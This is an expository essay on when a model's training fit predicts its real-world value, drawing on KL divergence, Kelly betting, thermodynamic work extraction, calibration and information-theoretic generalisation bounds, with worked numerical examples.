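# When a model's fit to its training data tracks the value it is meant to deliver, and what breaks the link

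## Fit, value, and what it means for one to track the other

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model until it fits past data well. The people who run the procedure usually want the model to perform well on future tasks, which they cannot measure in advance. So they choose between models by a score they can measure, such as the error on the training data, and trust that the model with the better score will also be more useful. This assumption is often correct. Working out when it holds, and how it fails, requires a few terms and a little information theory.

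### Record, candidate, fit and value

The record is the observed data a learner trains on, such as a collection of web text, a set of labelled X-rays, or a list of last year's prices. A candidate is one of the things being compared, and may be a finished model, a copy saved partway through training, or a single possible next update to a model.

Fit is any score computable from the training side alone, such as training loss or the amount of information about the record that a model has stored. A score that draws on the future tasks does not count as fit because, as Sudo (2026) points out in *Thermodynamics of Learning*, such a score is already the value. Fit scores can disagree with each other, so a claim that fit tracks value has to specify which score it is about. In one of Sudo's constructions, two possible updates store exactly the same amount of information about the record, but one performs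 far better than the other on the training tasks.

Value is the expected payoff on the target tasks, stated here as a gain over the best that one could do without the model. In a city where it rains nine days in ten, a forecasting model that is right on 92% of days adds only two percentage points, because someone who predicts rain every day is right on 90%. Sudo includes this comparison in the definition by subtracting the payoff of the best strategy the agent could work out from scratch without access to its memory. If the memory were scrambled instead and the agent carried on as before, part of the apparent gain would come from the losses the agent incurred by trusting the scrambled memory.

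The baseline is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it never changes their order. It does set the point at which a model is worth nothing.

Value also depends on the tasks. Sudo describes a memory that gains one more bit about its surroundings at every update, but whose value stays constant because no task lets an agent use those bits. If one task that uses them is added, the same updates all become valuable. In Sudo's setting, value can never fall below zero, because the agent knows the true probabilities and can always ignore its memory. People who believe a wrong model lack this protection and can end up worse off than with no model.

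### Log-loss, entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Log-loss scores a probability forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1/4 has a log-loss of 2 bits, and one who gave it 0.9 has a log-loss of about 0.15 bits. The log-likelihood of a record is its total log-loss with the sign reversed, so the candidate with the highest likelihood has the lowest total log-loss.

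Entropy, written H(X), is the expected log-loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities of X. No forecaster can have a lower expected log-loss. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the expected extra log-loss from using a model's probabilities in place of the true ones. A forecaster who treats the 90% coin as fair loses 1 bit per toss, while one who uses the true probabilities loses 0.469 bits on average, so the divergence is 0.531 bits. The measure is not symmetric, and treating a fair coin as a 90% coin adds 0.737 bits per toss. Expected log-loss is the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence. Entropy depends only on the source, so ranking models by expected log-loss on a source gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence from it.

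Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once one knows Y. A tip about a fair coin that is right 90% of the time, whichever way the coin fell, cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469, so it carries 0.531 bits. A perfect copy of the result carries 1 bit, and a tip about some unrelated coin carries none. The space a note takes up can exceed the information in it. One binary digit is enough to answer the question "did both of these coins land tails?", but since the answer is usually no, the digit carries only 0.811 bits about the two coins.

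When the reader of a note already has some relevant information, conditional mutual information measures only what the note adds. If the reader can see how the coin landed, even a perfectly accurate note of the result adds 0 bits.

Sudo, comparing his results with earlier work on likelihood, points out that log-loss and mutual information are different kinds of quantity. Anyone can compute log-loss from the record they hold, but mutual information is an average over all the records the source might have produced, and outside constructed examples it can only be estimated.

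### What tracking means

Tracking is agreement between the ranking of candidates by fit and their ranking by value. Sudo's two definitions look only at the top of each ranking:

- Tracking holds in the weak form if every candidate with the best fit also has the highest value.
- Strict misalignment holds if no candidate with the best fit has the highest value.

Weak tracking and strict misalignment can both fail to hold when candidates tie. If every candidate has the same fit score, all of them are best-fitting, and some are presumably not the most valuable, so weak tracking fails. But the most valuable candidate is also among the best-fitting, so there is no strict misalignment. The score is just uninformative. Sudo states the counterexamples in the strict form so that an uninformative score is not mistaken for a misleading one.

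Neither definition covers the order of candidates below the top, which requires a rank correlation. A common one, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of candidates that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The made-up figures below pair one set of fit scores for four candidates with three different sets of values.

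| Candidate | Fit | Value: even overstatement | Value: top right, rest reversed | Value: top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

When the top is right and the rest reversed, weak tracking holds although the correlation is zero. The best-fitting candidate is the most valuable, but the second-best-fitting is the least valuable. When the top two are swapped, the correlation is fairly high but there is strict misalignment. With ten candidates and only the top two swapped, tau would be 0.96 and the misalignment would still be strict. Which measure matters therefore depends on the use. Someone deploying one model cares about the top, while someone predicting how a whole family of models will perform cares about the correlation. Strict misalignment can also do little harm.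 In the swapped column, choosing by fit loses one unit of value out of five.

### Errors of level and errors of order

In the even overstatement column, fit is 3 higher than value for every candidate. The ranking is still correct because an equal error cancels when one compares candidates. This is an error of level. An error of order occurs only when the overstatement differs enough between candidates to change their ranking.

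How much is enough follows from a line of algebra. Call the error of a candidate its fit minus its value, with both in the same units. Then for two candidates A and B,

value(A) − value(B) = [fit(A) − fit(B)] − [error(A) − error(B)].

If A has a higher fit than B, it also has a higher value unless A's error (its fit minus its value) exceeds B's by at least the gap in fit. Suppose that fit and value differ by at most e for every candidate, in either direction. A's error can then exceed B's by at most 2e, which happens when A's fit is e too high and B's is e too low. So if two candidates differ in fit by more than 2e, the one with the higher fit also has the higher value.

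With e = 0.3 bits, a candidate with a fit of 5.0 is worth at least 0.2 bits more than one with a fit of 4.2. It may or may not be worth more than one with a fit of 4.6, since the true values could be as far reversed as 4.7 and 4.9. The bound guarantees that the better-fitting candidate is worth more only when the two fits differ by more than 2e, here 0.6 bits. By the same reasoning, the best-fitting candidate is worth at most 2e less than the most valuable one.

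The bound can also be tightened when most of the error is common to all candidates. If every fit score is too high by between 2.9 and 3.1, then e is 3.1 and the guarantee is nearly useless. Subtracting 3 from every score lowers e to 0.1 without changing the ranking. Because ranking depends on the spread of the errors, training scores can be very poor estimates of later performance and still be a good guide to which model to pick.

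### A bettor with a small notebook

A betting game makes these terms concrete. Someone tosses some fair coins and covers the results. A bettor sees a record of results and can write a few binary digits in a notebook before giving the record back. A bookmaker then offers bets on the covered coins, one at a time, at even odds, so a correct call doubles the stake and a wrong one loses it. The bettor can bet the winnings from one coin on the next. The candidates are the different notes the bettor could write. One measure of fit is the mutual information between the notes and the record.

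A bettor without notes has no edge on a fair coin at even odds and does best by staking nothing. A bettor who knows how the coin will land stakes everything and doubles the money. Value is the expected number of doublings beyond what a bettor without notes would get. Kelly (1956) analysed this situation in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, using a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games before they become public. By staking everything on each game at even money, the gambler has 2^N times the original stake after N games.

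Counting doublings instead of money changes which strategy is best. If the tips are right only 90% of the time, staking everything on each tip gives the highest expected amount of money, about 127,000 times the original stake after 20 bets. But it also leaves the gambler broke with a probability of 88%, because one wrong tip is enough. Kelly chose the logarithm of capital because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and he stressed that this had nothing to do with how much the gambler enjoys money. Value also depends on what the user can do with the payoff. Kelly noted that a gambler who may bet one dollar a week and may not reinvest the winnings should maximise expected winnings instead.

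Suppose the record lists three coins, all three come up for betting, and the notebook holds two digits. Copying two results gives a fit of 2 bits and a value of two doublings, because each bit known for certain is worth exactly one doubling. Copying one result gives 1 bit and one doubling. Using a single digit to note whether the first two coins both landed tails gives 0.811 bits and, if the bettor spreads the stakes well, 0.811 doublings on average. For every candidate, the fit in bits equals the value in doublings, so fit and value also rank the candidates in the same order.

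The notebook is small because a bettor with unlimited room would copy the whole record and have nothing to choose between. Erkip and Cover (1998), in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, studied a closely related problem, in which an investor cannot see a piece of relevant information directly and receives only a limited number of bits describing it. They asked which bits to send and how much faster the investor's wealth can grow as a result. The gain in growth, counted in doublings, never exceeds the number of bits sent and can be much smaller. Each further bit adds no more than the one before. In a horse race, the first bits can each add at most the square of the maximal correlation between the information and the winner (the highest correlation one can get by assigning numbers to the values of each). If that correlation is 0.5, the first bits each add at most a quarter of a doubling.

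The coin game is an illustration adapted from Sudo's physical devices, which have a finite memory in place of the notebook and a two-state register in place of the coin. Their payoff is mechanical work. A register in a known state yields a fixed amount, kT ln 2 (Boltzmann's constant times temperature times the natural logarithm of 2), whereas a known coin yields a doubling. Sudo's preprint is unreviewed and relies in places on unpublished companion manuscripts. Its theorems are about exactly specified devices, and Sudo states explicitly that they are not a theory of statistical generalisation. The coin game's arithmetic is based on Kelly and does not depend on these theorems.

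Sudo changes four features of such a setting one at a time: the target tasks, the content of the record, the ways the memory's contents can be used, and the budget. Sudo shows that each change can reverse the ranking, but does not claim that the list is complete. Sample size and strong selection are additional factors.

- With too small a sample, the notes that fit best may describe accidents of the tosses that happened to be in the record.
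- After a shift, the bookmaker offers different coins from the ones that mattered when the bettor chose what to write down.
- Surplus information fills the notebook with results on which nobody will ever take a bet, and every such result raises the fit.
- Limits on use make a perfect note worthless when the bettor can see the coin anyway, or has no way of betting on it.
- A cap on memory, computation or attempts can put one note out of use and leave another usable, so the order of the candidates may change with the cap alone.
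- Hard selection among many candidates on an imperfect score tends to pick one whose score is too high, which is the effect behind Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

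## Settings in which better fit is exactly more value

In the coin game, each bit in the notebook let the bettor double their money once, because the bettor could use everything in the notes to set stakes. Better fit also earns more money when models are only partly right, as long as the bettor can stake money in proportion to their probabilities. Most decisions do not allow this. In those cases, a good fit still limits how much a person can lose by trusting a model, but comparing the fit of two models is no longer enough to tell which is better.

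### Staking in proportion to a model

Suppose a bookmaker returns α_s dollars for each dollar staked on outcome s if s occurs. A bettor with a model q divides the whole capital among the outcomes in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a fraction q(s) goes on outcome s. When s occurs, the bettor's capital becomes α_s q(s) times what it was. If the true distribution is p, the expected growth per bet, in doublings, is

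G(q) = Σ p(s) log₂[α_s q(s)].

This is Kelly's general formula, applied to a gambler who has no private wire. A bettor who knows the true probabilities stakes p(s) on each outcome instead. Subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the odds:

G(p) − G(q) = Σ p(s) log₂[p(s)/q(s)] = KL(p‖q).

A wrong model lowers the growth rate of the bettor's money by exactly its KL divergence from the truth, whatever the odds. This is because the best gambler ignores the posted odds when dividing up the money, a surprising fact that Kelly remarked on, though he did not write the difference as a KL divergence.

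The agreement also holds on any particular record of results. Over a series of bets, the logarithm of the bettor's capital grows by the model's log-likelihood plus a term for the odds. The odds term is the same for every model, so the model with the highest likelihood on a record would also have made the most money on it. How much it makes on new results depends on p, and the record is only a sample from p.

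The table below is for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker who pays even money. The last column gives the bettor's capital after 100 tosses, 60 of them heads, as a multiple of the starting capital.

| Model's probability of heads | KL divergence (bits) | Growth (doublings per toss) | Capital after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.029 | 7.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
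| 0.50 | 0.029 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.035 | −0.006 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.449 | −0.420 | less than a trillionth |

In every row, the divergence and the growth add up to 0.029, the growth rate of a bettor who knows the coin's bias. The bettor in the last row is right that heads is more likely, but stakes 90% of the money on it and keeps only a fifth of the capital each time the coin lands tails.

Kelly's result depends on the bookmaker taking no cut. A bettor can then spread money over all the outcomes so that it comes back whatever happens, which makes staking everything no riskier than holding some cash. Once the bookmaker takes a cut, the best gambler holds some cash, in an amount that depends on the odds, and a model that fits better can earn less. Suppose the bookmaker returns $1.80 per winning dollar instead of $2, and each bettor follows Kelly's rule for those odds. A bettor whose model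 gives heads a probability of 0.49 finds neither side worth a bet and keeps the money. A bettor whose model gives 0.70 puts 32.5% of the capital on heads each time and loses about 0.027 doublings per toss, even though the 0.70 model is slightly closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.033 bits against 0.035.

### Work extracted from a string of symbols

Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2021), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, derived the same relation for physical devices. Their agents take in a string of symbols, each stored in a small system such as a spin that points up or down. An agent turns whatever it can predict about the string into work, for example by lifting a weight. Its design embodies a model that assigns a probability to every possible string. The paper's selection procedure gives every candidate agent a copy of the same training string and picks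 the one that extracts the most work.

For an efficient agent, the average work from a training string of L symbols is

W = kT × (log-likelihood in nats + L ln|Y|),

where |Y| is the number of different symbols. Again the second term is common to all candidates, so the agent that extracts the most work is the one whose model has the highest likelihood. With two symbols, the formula is that of the even-money bettor, with kT ln 2 of work in place of each doubling. An agent that treats the symbols as tosses of a fair coin extracts nothing. If an agent's model gives the actual string less probability than a fair coin would, the agent has to spend work and the weight drops.

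Boyd and colleagues consider a string that alternates between 0 and 1 but may start with either. An agent without memory gains nothing, because each symbol on its own looks random. An agent with memory can use the first symbol to predict the rest. Its model gives each of the two possible ten-symbol strings a probability of 1/2, so by the formula it extracts nine units of kT ln 2 out of a possible ten.

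The result covers only efficient agents, which waste no energy when the symbols follow the agent's model. This excludes devices that lose energy as heat even when their predictions are right. It also excludes devices whose memory drops information about the past that would help predict the future, because the work that information could have yielded is lost for good. Outside this class, an agent with a better model may still extract less work than another because it wastes more energy.

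The work in the formula also comes from the same string used to select the agent. Boyd and colleagues want the selected agent to keep extracting work as new symbols arrive, but they left its long-term performance to future research, including a sequel on overfitting.

An agent that is still learning as it works suffers a similar loss when its model is wrong. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that extracts work from a quantum source over many episodes. Even the best policy dissipates some energy, because the agent must disturb the source to learn about it. The agent loses further work because it does not yet know the source, and this loss is exactly its regret, the total shortfall from what the best policy would have extracted.

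### Conditions for exact agreement

In the settings above, an agent acts on the same outcomes that its model describes. Sudo separates the record from the thing the agent will act on, and lists conditions under which value equals kT times the information stored about the record:

- The target is the source of the record. In the coin game, the bookmaker takes bets on the coins whose results the bettor saw.
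- The record is a faithful copy of what the agent will act on, with no errors and nothing extra.
- Nothing stops the agent from reading what it needs or from acting on the target.
- Given the memory and any side information, every outcome is either certain or one of several equally likely ones.
- Fit counts only the information that the memory adds to the side information.

The last condition matters when some of the stored information is available anyway. Unadjusted fit also gives the right ranking if the memory and the record are jointly independent of the side information. It is not enough for the record alone to be independent of the side information, because the memory may reveal something about the record only when combined with the side information, as an encrypted message does with its key.

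A note that answers "did both coins land tails?" meets the condition about equally likely outcomes, because the answer "no" leaves three equally likely results. A tip that is right 90% of the time doesn't meet it, because it leaves one outcome more likely than the other. Kelly's gambler can still get the full 0.531 doublings per bet from such a tip, but only by accepting a fall to a fifth of the capital whenever the tip is wrong. Sudo's devices have a budget that limits how far their running account may fall below zero, and a device with a budget of zero cannot accept any such loss.

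A bettor never loses capital when the remaining outcomes are equally likely. If each of the four results of two coin tosses pays four for one and one result has been ruled out, a bettor who spreads the capital evenly over the other three ends up with 4/3 of it whichever occurs. The budget therefore makes no difference on this class of tasks. For a noisy copy with error rate ε, Sudo proves only that the value cannot exceed kT times the information, and conjectures that a budget of kT ln(1/(2ε)) is enough to reach that limit. At an error rate of 10%, this budget is kT ln 5, which matches the loss of a bettor whose capital falls to a fifth of its starting value.

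Sudo presents these conditions as sufficient for agreement. The preprint shows only independence from the side information to be necessary for a general guarantee, in the version with unadjusted fit. The counterexamples for changed targets, surplus records and limited budgets each change some other condition as well. Sudo also treats the result of Boyd and colleagues as a parallel rather than a special case. Their agents act on the training string itself, so there is no separate record that could be an unfaithful copy.

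### Decisions with bounded payoffs

A doctor who must either operate or wait cannot do 60% of one and 40% of the other. For choices like this, let u(a,y) be the payoff from action a when the outcome is y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let a_p be the best action under the true distribution p, and a_q the best action under the model q. The cost of acting on the model is

cost = Σ p(y)[u(a_p,y) − u(a_q,y)].

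The same sum with q(y) in place of p(y) is zero or negative, because a_q is the best action under q. Subtracting it therefore cannot make the total smaller:

cost ≤ Σ [p(y) − q(y)][u(a_p,y) − u(a_q,y)] ≤ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

The second step holds because two payoffs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds the sum on the right by √(2 KL), with the KL divergence measured in nats.

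For two outcomes, the inequality follows from a little calculus. Let p and q be the two probabilities of heads. With p held fixed, the derivative of the divergence with respect to q is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)]. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the derivative is at least 4|q − p| in size. Integrating from p to q gives KL ≥ 2(q − p)², so the sum of absolute differences, 2|q − p|, is at most √(2 KL). With more than two outcomes, we can put those that are more probable under p than under q into one group and the rest into another. This grouping leaves the sum of absolute differences unchanged and cannot raise the divergence, so the inequality still holds.

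Acting on q when p is true therefore loses at most √(2 KL). The same bound applies to averages over many situations, with the model's average excess log-loss in place of KL. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small loss requires a much smaller divergence. To guarantee losing at most 0.01, for example, the divergence must be at most 0.00005 nats.

The bound limits the loss, but a model that fits better can still lose more. Suppose a correct call on the 60% coin pays 1 and a wrong call pays 0. Someone using the model that gives heads a probability of 0.49 calls tails, is right 40% of the time, and loses 0.2 per call on average compared with calling heads. That model's divergence is about 0.024 nats, so its bound is about 0.22. Someone using the 0.90 model calls heads and loses nothing, although its divergence is about 0.311 nats and its bound is 0.79. For bettors who staked in proportion,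 the 0.49 model was the better of the two.

A small enough divergence rules out the wrong call. A model can lead to a call of tails only if it gives heads a probability of 0.5 or less, and any such model has a divergence of at least 0.020 nats. The fit needed depends on how close the decision is. With a 51% coin, the threshold falls to about 0.0002 nats, though a wrong call then loses only 0.02.

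The reason for the reversal is easiest to see with a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and is on sale at some price t. A person buys it if their model gives heads a probability above t. Using q instead of p changes the decision only when the price lies between the two, and the mistake then costs |t − p| on average. The KL divergence adds up these costs over all prices between p and q, dividing each by t(1 − t), so that prices near 0 and 1 count for more:

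KL(p‖q) = ∫ |t − p| / [t(1 − t)] dt, taken over the prices between p and q.

The 0.49 model causes mistakes only at prices between 0.49 and 0.60, and the 0.90 model only at prices between 0.60 and 0.90. The 0.90 model's mistakes are larger in total, but someone who faces a price of 0.50 makes a mistake only with the 0.49 model.

### Proper scoring rules and surrogate losses

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Two examples are log-loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). In terms of tickets, the Brier score gives equal weight to every price. A decision problem also defines a proper scoring rule, which scores each forecast by the payoff of the action that is best according to that forecast. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) uses this link to measure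 calibration error by its effect on decisions.

Someone who trains a model on log-loss and then uses it to make decisions is fitting the model with one proper scoring rule, while another measures the value of the decisions. Both rules rank the true probabilities highest, but they may rank other forecasts differently.

Classification has the same mismatch. People want a classifier with a low error rate, but the error rate changes only when a prediction switches from one label to another. A small adjustment to the model usually leaves the error rate unchanged, so the training procedure has no direction to follow. Engineers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Two common choices are log-loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the classifier's score for the correct label and is negative when the classifier chooses the wrong one.

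A surrogate is suitable if minimising it over all possible predictions yields the right label in every case. The excess surrogate loss then bounds the excess error rate. For log-loss, the bound is √(2 KL). For hinge loss, the excess error rate is at most the excess loss itself, with no square root.

These guarantees help only if training can get close to the best possible prediction. If the only candidate models for the 60% coin predict 0.49 and 0.90, minimising log-loss selects the 0.49 model, even though it is the worse classifier. More data makes that selection more certain.

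### Forecasts for every decision-maker

A weather service does not know what decisions its users will base on its forecasts. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) study forecasts of yes-or-no events for users with unknown payoffs. They measure each user's regret, the extra payoff the user would have had from always taking the one action that was best overall, without assuming that the events have true probabilities. They show that a forecaster who optimises one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for every user.

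A forecast can score better than another and still lose its user money. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0 on 50 days, all of which stay dry, and 0.9 on another 50, of which 40 are wet. The total Brier score is 8.5, where lower is better. The best constant forecast, 0.4 every day, scores 24. Each day a user can pay $0.85 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A user who follows the forecaster buys 50 tickets for $42.50 and gets back $40. A user who follows the constant forecast buys none and so avoids the $2.50 loss.

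Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest regret under any bounded scoring rule. Average regret shrinks towards zero for every user if and only if the average U-calibration error does. Their algorithm keeps the total error after T forecasts to the order of √T, so quadrupling the number of forecasts halves the bound on the average error. This matches the best possible rate for a single scoring rule.

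Calibration is a stricter standard. It requires that events given a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time, but in the example they happen 80% of the time. The matching notion of regret is swap regret, which measures how much better the user could have done by replacing each action with another wherever it occurred, for instance by not buying on every day when they bought. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them has any swap regret, whatever decision they face.

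*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) turns this into a measure of the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain if the forecaster corrected the stated probabilities. In the example, changing 0.9 to 0.8 saves the buyer of $0.85 tickets the whole $2.50. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) gives a method that keeps swap regret low for all users at once, but its bound grows with the number of actions available to them. Hu and Wu's bound does not depend on the number of actions, and for average swap regret it falls roughly as log T/√T.

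Forecasts over many possible outcomes are harder to calibrate, because the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose decision calibration, which requires only that a given set of decision-makers be unable to tell the predicted distribution from the true one. This takes a manageable amount of data if each decision-maker chooses among a limited number of actions. In tests on skin-lesion images and on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their method led to better decisions than existing ways of recalibrating a neural network. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that users' swap regret is at most proportional to the decision-calibration error times the number of actions. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*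 (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still uninformative. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain on each of the 100 days is perfectly calibrated, but it is worth nothing to anyone who already knows how often it rains. At a ticket price of $0.50, its users never buy, while users of the miscalibrated forecasts make $15. At $0.85, the constant forecast is better, because its users avoid the $2.50 that users of the miscalibrated forecasts lose. Once the miscalibrated forecaster changes 0.9 to 0.8, the corrected forecasts are at least as good as the constant one at every price.

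## Fit on the sample and fit to its source

The model that would have made a bettor the most money on recorded outcomes may not be the best one for new outcomes, even from the same source. Any finite sample contains accidental patterns, and a training procedure fits them along with the real ones.

A model's generalisation gap is its expected loss on fresh data from the same source minus its loss on the training sample. Ranking candidate models by training loss can put them in the wrong order only if their gaps differ. More data from the source shrinks the gaps, but it cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

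### How far a choice can overfit

A model picked without looking at the sample has an expected gap of zero, because its sample loss is an average of independent draws of its loss. A gap arises when the choice depends on the sample, and mutual information measures that dependence. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used it to bound the error of an analyst who reports one estimate out of many. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to learners that choose from infinitely many models. For n independent examples and losses between 0 and 1,

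expected gap ≤ √(I/2n),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the examples and the chosen model.

The proof compares two ways of pairing a model with a sample. In the real pairing, the learner chose the model from that sample. In the scrambled pairing, the model comes from a separately drawn sample, so the model and the sample it is paired with are independent. The KL divergence of the real pairing from the scrambled one is I. For any function f, the mean of f in the real pairing is at most I plus the logarithm of the mean of e^f in the scrambled pairing.

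Now let f be the gap multiplied by a positive number λ. In the scrambled pairing, the gap is an average of n independent terms, each with mean zero and a range of at most 1. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, then limits the mean of e^f to e^(λ²/8n). Therefore

λ × expected gap ≤ I + λ²/8n.

Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(8nI) gives the bound.

With I = 50 nats and n = 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.05. When a learner picks the best of 1,000 fixed models, its choice contains at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information about the sample, so its expected gap on 10,000 examples is at most 0.019. The gap can come close to this limit. If 1,000 models guess independently at 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best gets about 51.6% of them right but only 50% of new ones, a gap of about 0.016. Russo and Zou show that for the best of m independent, normally distributed estimates, the bound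 becomes exact as m grows.

Less selective choices overfit less. Picking at random from the top 100 of the 1,000 models gives an expected gap of at most 0.011. The gap also shrinks when one model is clearly better than the rest, because the choice then depends little on the sample. If one model wins on 99% of samples and the others share the remaining 1% equally, the choice carries at most 0.13 nats of information about the sample, and the bound falls to 0.0025.

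### From an average gap to the order of two models

The bound covers the chosen model's average gap over all the samples the learner might have received. An average gap of 0.05 could mean no gap on 19 samples out of 20 and a gap of 1 on the other. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average. Xu and Raginsky therefore prove separate results for the size of the gap, regardless of sign. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the average size is at most 0.0503, barely above the earlier bound. But the bound they prove with 95% probability is much looser, at 0.45.

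Ranking two models requires a guarantee for both, but the bound covers only the one the learner chose. The classical approach gives a guarantee for every model on a list fixed in advance. For each model, the chance that its loss on a sample of n examples differs from its expected loss by more than α is at most 2e^(−2nα²). Summing these chances over the list bounds the chance that any model is off by that much. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, every sample loss is within 0.023 of the expected loss with 95% probability. When this holds, any two models whose sample losses differ by more than 0.046 are ranked correctly.

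A smaller difference in measured error is enough to tell similar models apart, because they make many of the same mistakes. If two classifiers each have an error rate of 10%, the standard error of each measured rate is 0.003 on 10,000 examples. If they disagree on 2% of inputs, the standard error of the difference between them is at most 0.0014. These figures also assume that nobody used the sample to build the classifiers. A training procedure that can produce billions of different models needs another kind of guarantee.

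### Counting revealed examples

The mutual information between a learner's output and its sample can be infinite even when learning is easy. For instance, a learner that outputs the average of exact measurements reveals a number with infinitely many digits. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, describe the same problem for learning a cut-off point on a line. Classical theory shows a modest sample is enough for this task. Yet for some source of data on an infinite domain, the output of any learner that always returns a cut-off consistent with its sample has unbounded mutual information with that sample.

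Their remedy is to count how many training examples someone could recognise from the model:

1. Draw 2n examples from the source and arrange them in n pairs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training sample. The other is a "ghost" that the learner never sees.
3. Train the model, then show an observer the model and all the pairs.
4. Measure how much the model reduces the observer's uncertainty about the coin tosses.

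The result is the conditional mutual information (CMI), which cannot exceed one bit per pair, however many digits each example has. A learner that reveals 50 of its examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of 50 bits, or about 35 nats.

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(2 CMI/n), or 0.083 for this learner with 10,000 examples. When the training loss is zero, a sharper bound limits the expected loss on fresh data to 3 CMI/n, or about 0.01. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound CMI using older explanations of generalisation. For example, a model that depends on only k of its training examples has a CMI of at most k ln(2n) nats.

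Other refinements measure different information. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) uses the information the model shares with each individual example, and *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) measures the information in a model's predictions instead of its weights.

### When the loss has no ceiling

Log-loss has no upper limit, so a model fitted to a small sample can do arbitrarily badly on the source. Suppose a coin lands tails 10% of the time and the first ten tosses are all heads, which has a 35% chance of happening. The model with the highest likelihood gives tails a probability of zero. Its log-loss on the sample is 0, the lowest possible, but a bettor who follows it loses everything the first time the coin lands tails.

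Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, found the same failure in devices that extract work from a string of symbols. They generated 100 symbols from a source with five hidden states. For each n up to 100, they looked for the devices with one, two and three memory states that extracted the most work from the first n symbols. Adding memory never reduced the work extracted from these training symbols. But for n up to about 50, the three-state device that did best in training had an expected work of minus infinity on further symbols from the source.

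The device makes a separate prediction in each memory state, based on how often each symbol arrived while it was in that state. If the training string is short, one of the symbols may never have arrived in one of the three states, and the device then treats that symbol as impossible there. The work it wastes per symbol is the KL divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities, which is infinite if the missing symbol can occur in that state. With about 100 training symbols, the same three-state design came close to the most work the source allows. The crossover at 50 comes from one randomly generated string, so it is not a general rule about how much data a device needs.

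Boyd and colleagues prevent the infinite loss by including the energy each device needs to set up its predictions. Probabilities near zero take more energy, which has the effect of adding a constant to every count before calculating the frequencies. Adding 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the probability of something that has not happened yet. After ten heads, it gives tails a probability of 1/12. A bettor who uses this estimate loses only 0.0025 doublings per toss compared with one who knows the true probability. The model has a worse log-loss on the sample than the raw frequencies do, 1.26 bits against 0, but it is far more valuable.

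### Guarantees from short descriptions

A guarantee for every model a training procedure might produce is possible if simpler models get tighter bounds. Fix a code, before seeing the data, that gives each model its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of model h's string, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all models is at most 1. Each model can therefore have a share 2^(−L(h)) of the total allowed failure probability δ. Adding up the chances of failure as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

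expected loss ≤ training loss + √([L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/2n).

With δ at 1%, this formula gives a gap of at most 0.17 for a model that compresses to 10 kilobytes and is trained on a million independent examples. The bound doesn't depend on how the learner searched for the model or how many parameters the model has before compression. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the idea to learners that output a probability distribution over models. They replace the code length with the KL divergence of this distribution from one fixed in advance.

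This framework is hard to apply to large language models. The words in a document depend on each other, so the independent examples are whole documents, and a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) instead work with single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their bound applies to a model after quantisation and smoothing. Quantisation stores each parameter in a few bits, and smoothing mixes a small uniform probability for every token into the model's predictions. Smoothing caps the log-loss, much as Laplace's rule does for the coin.

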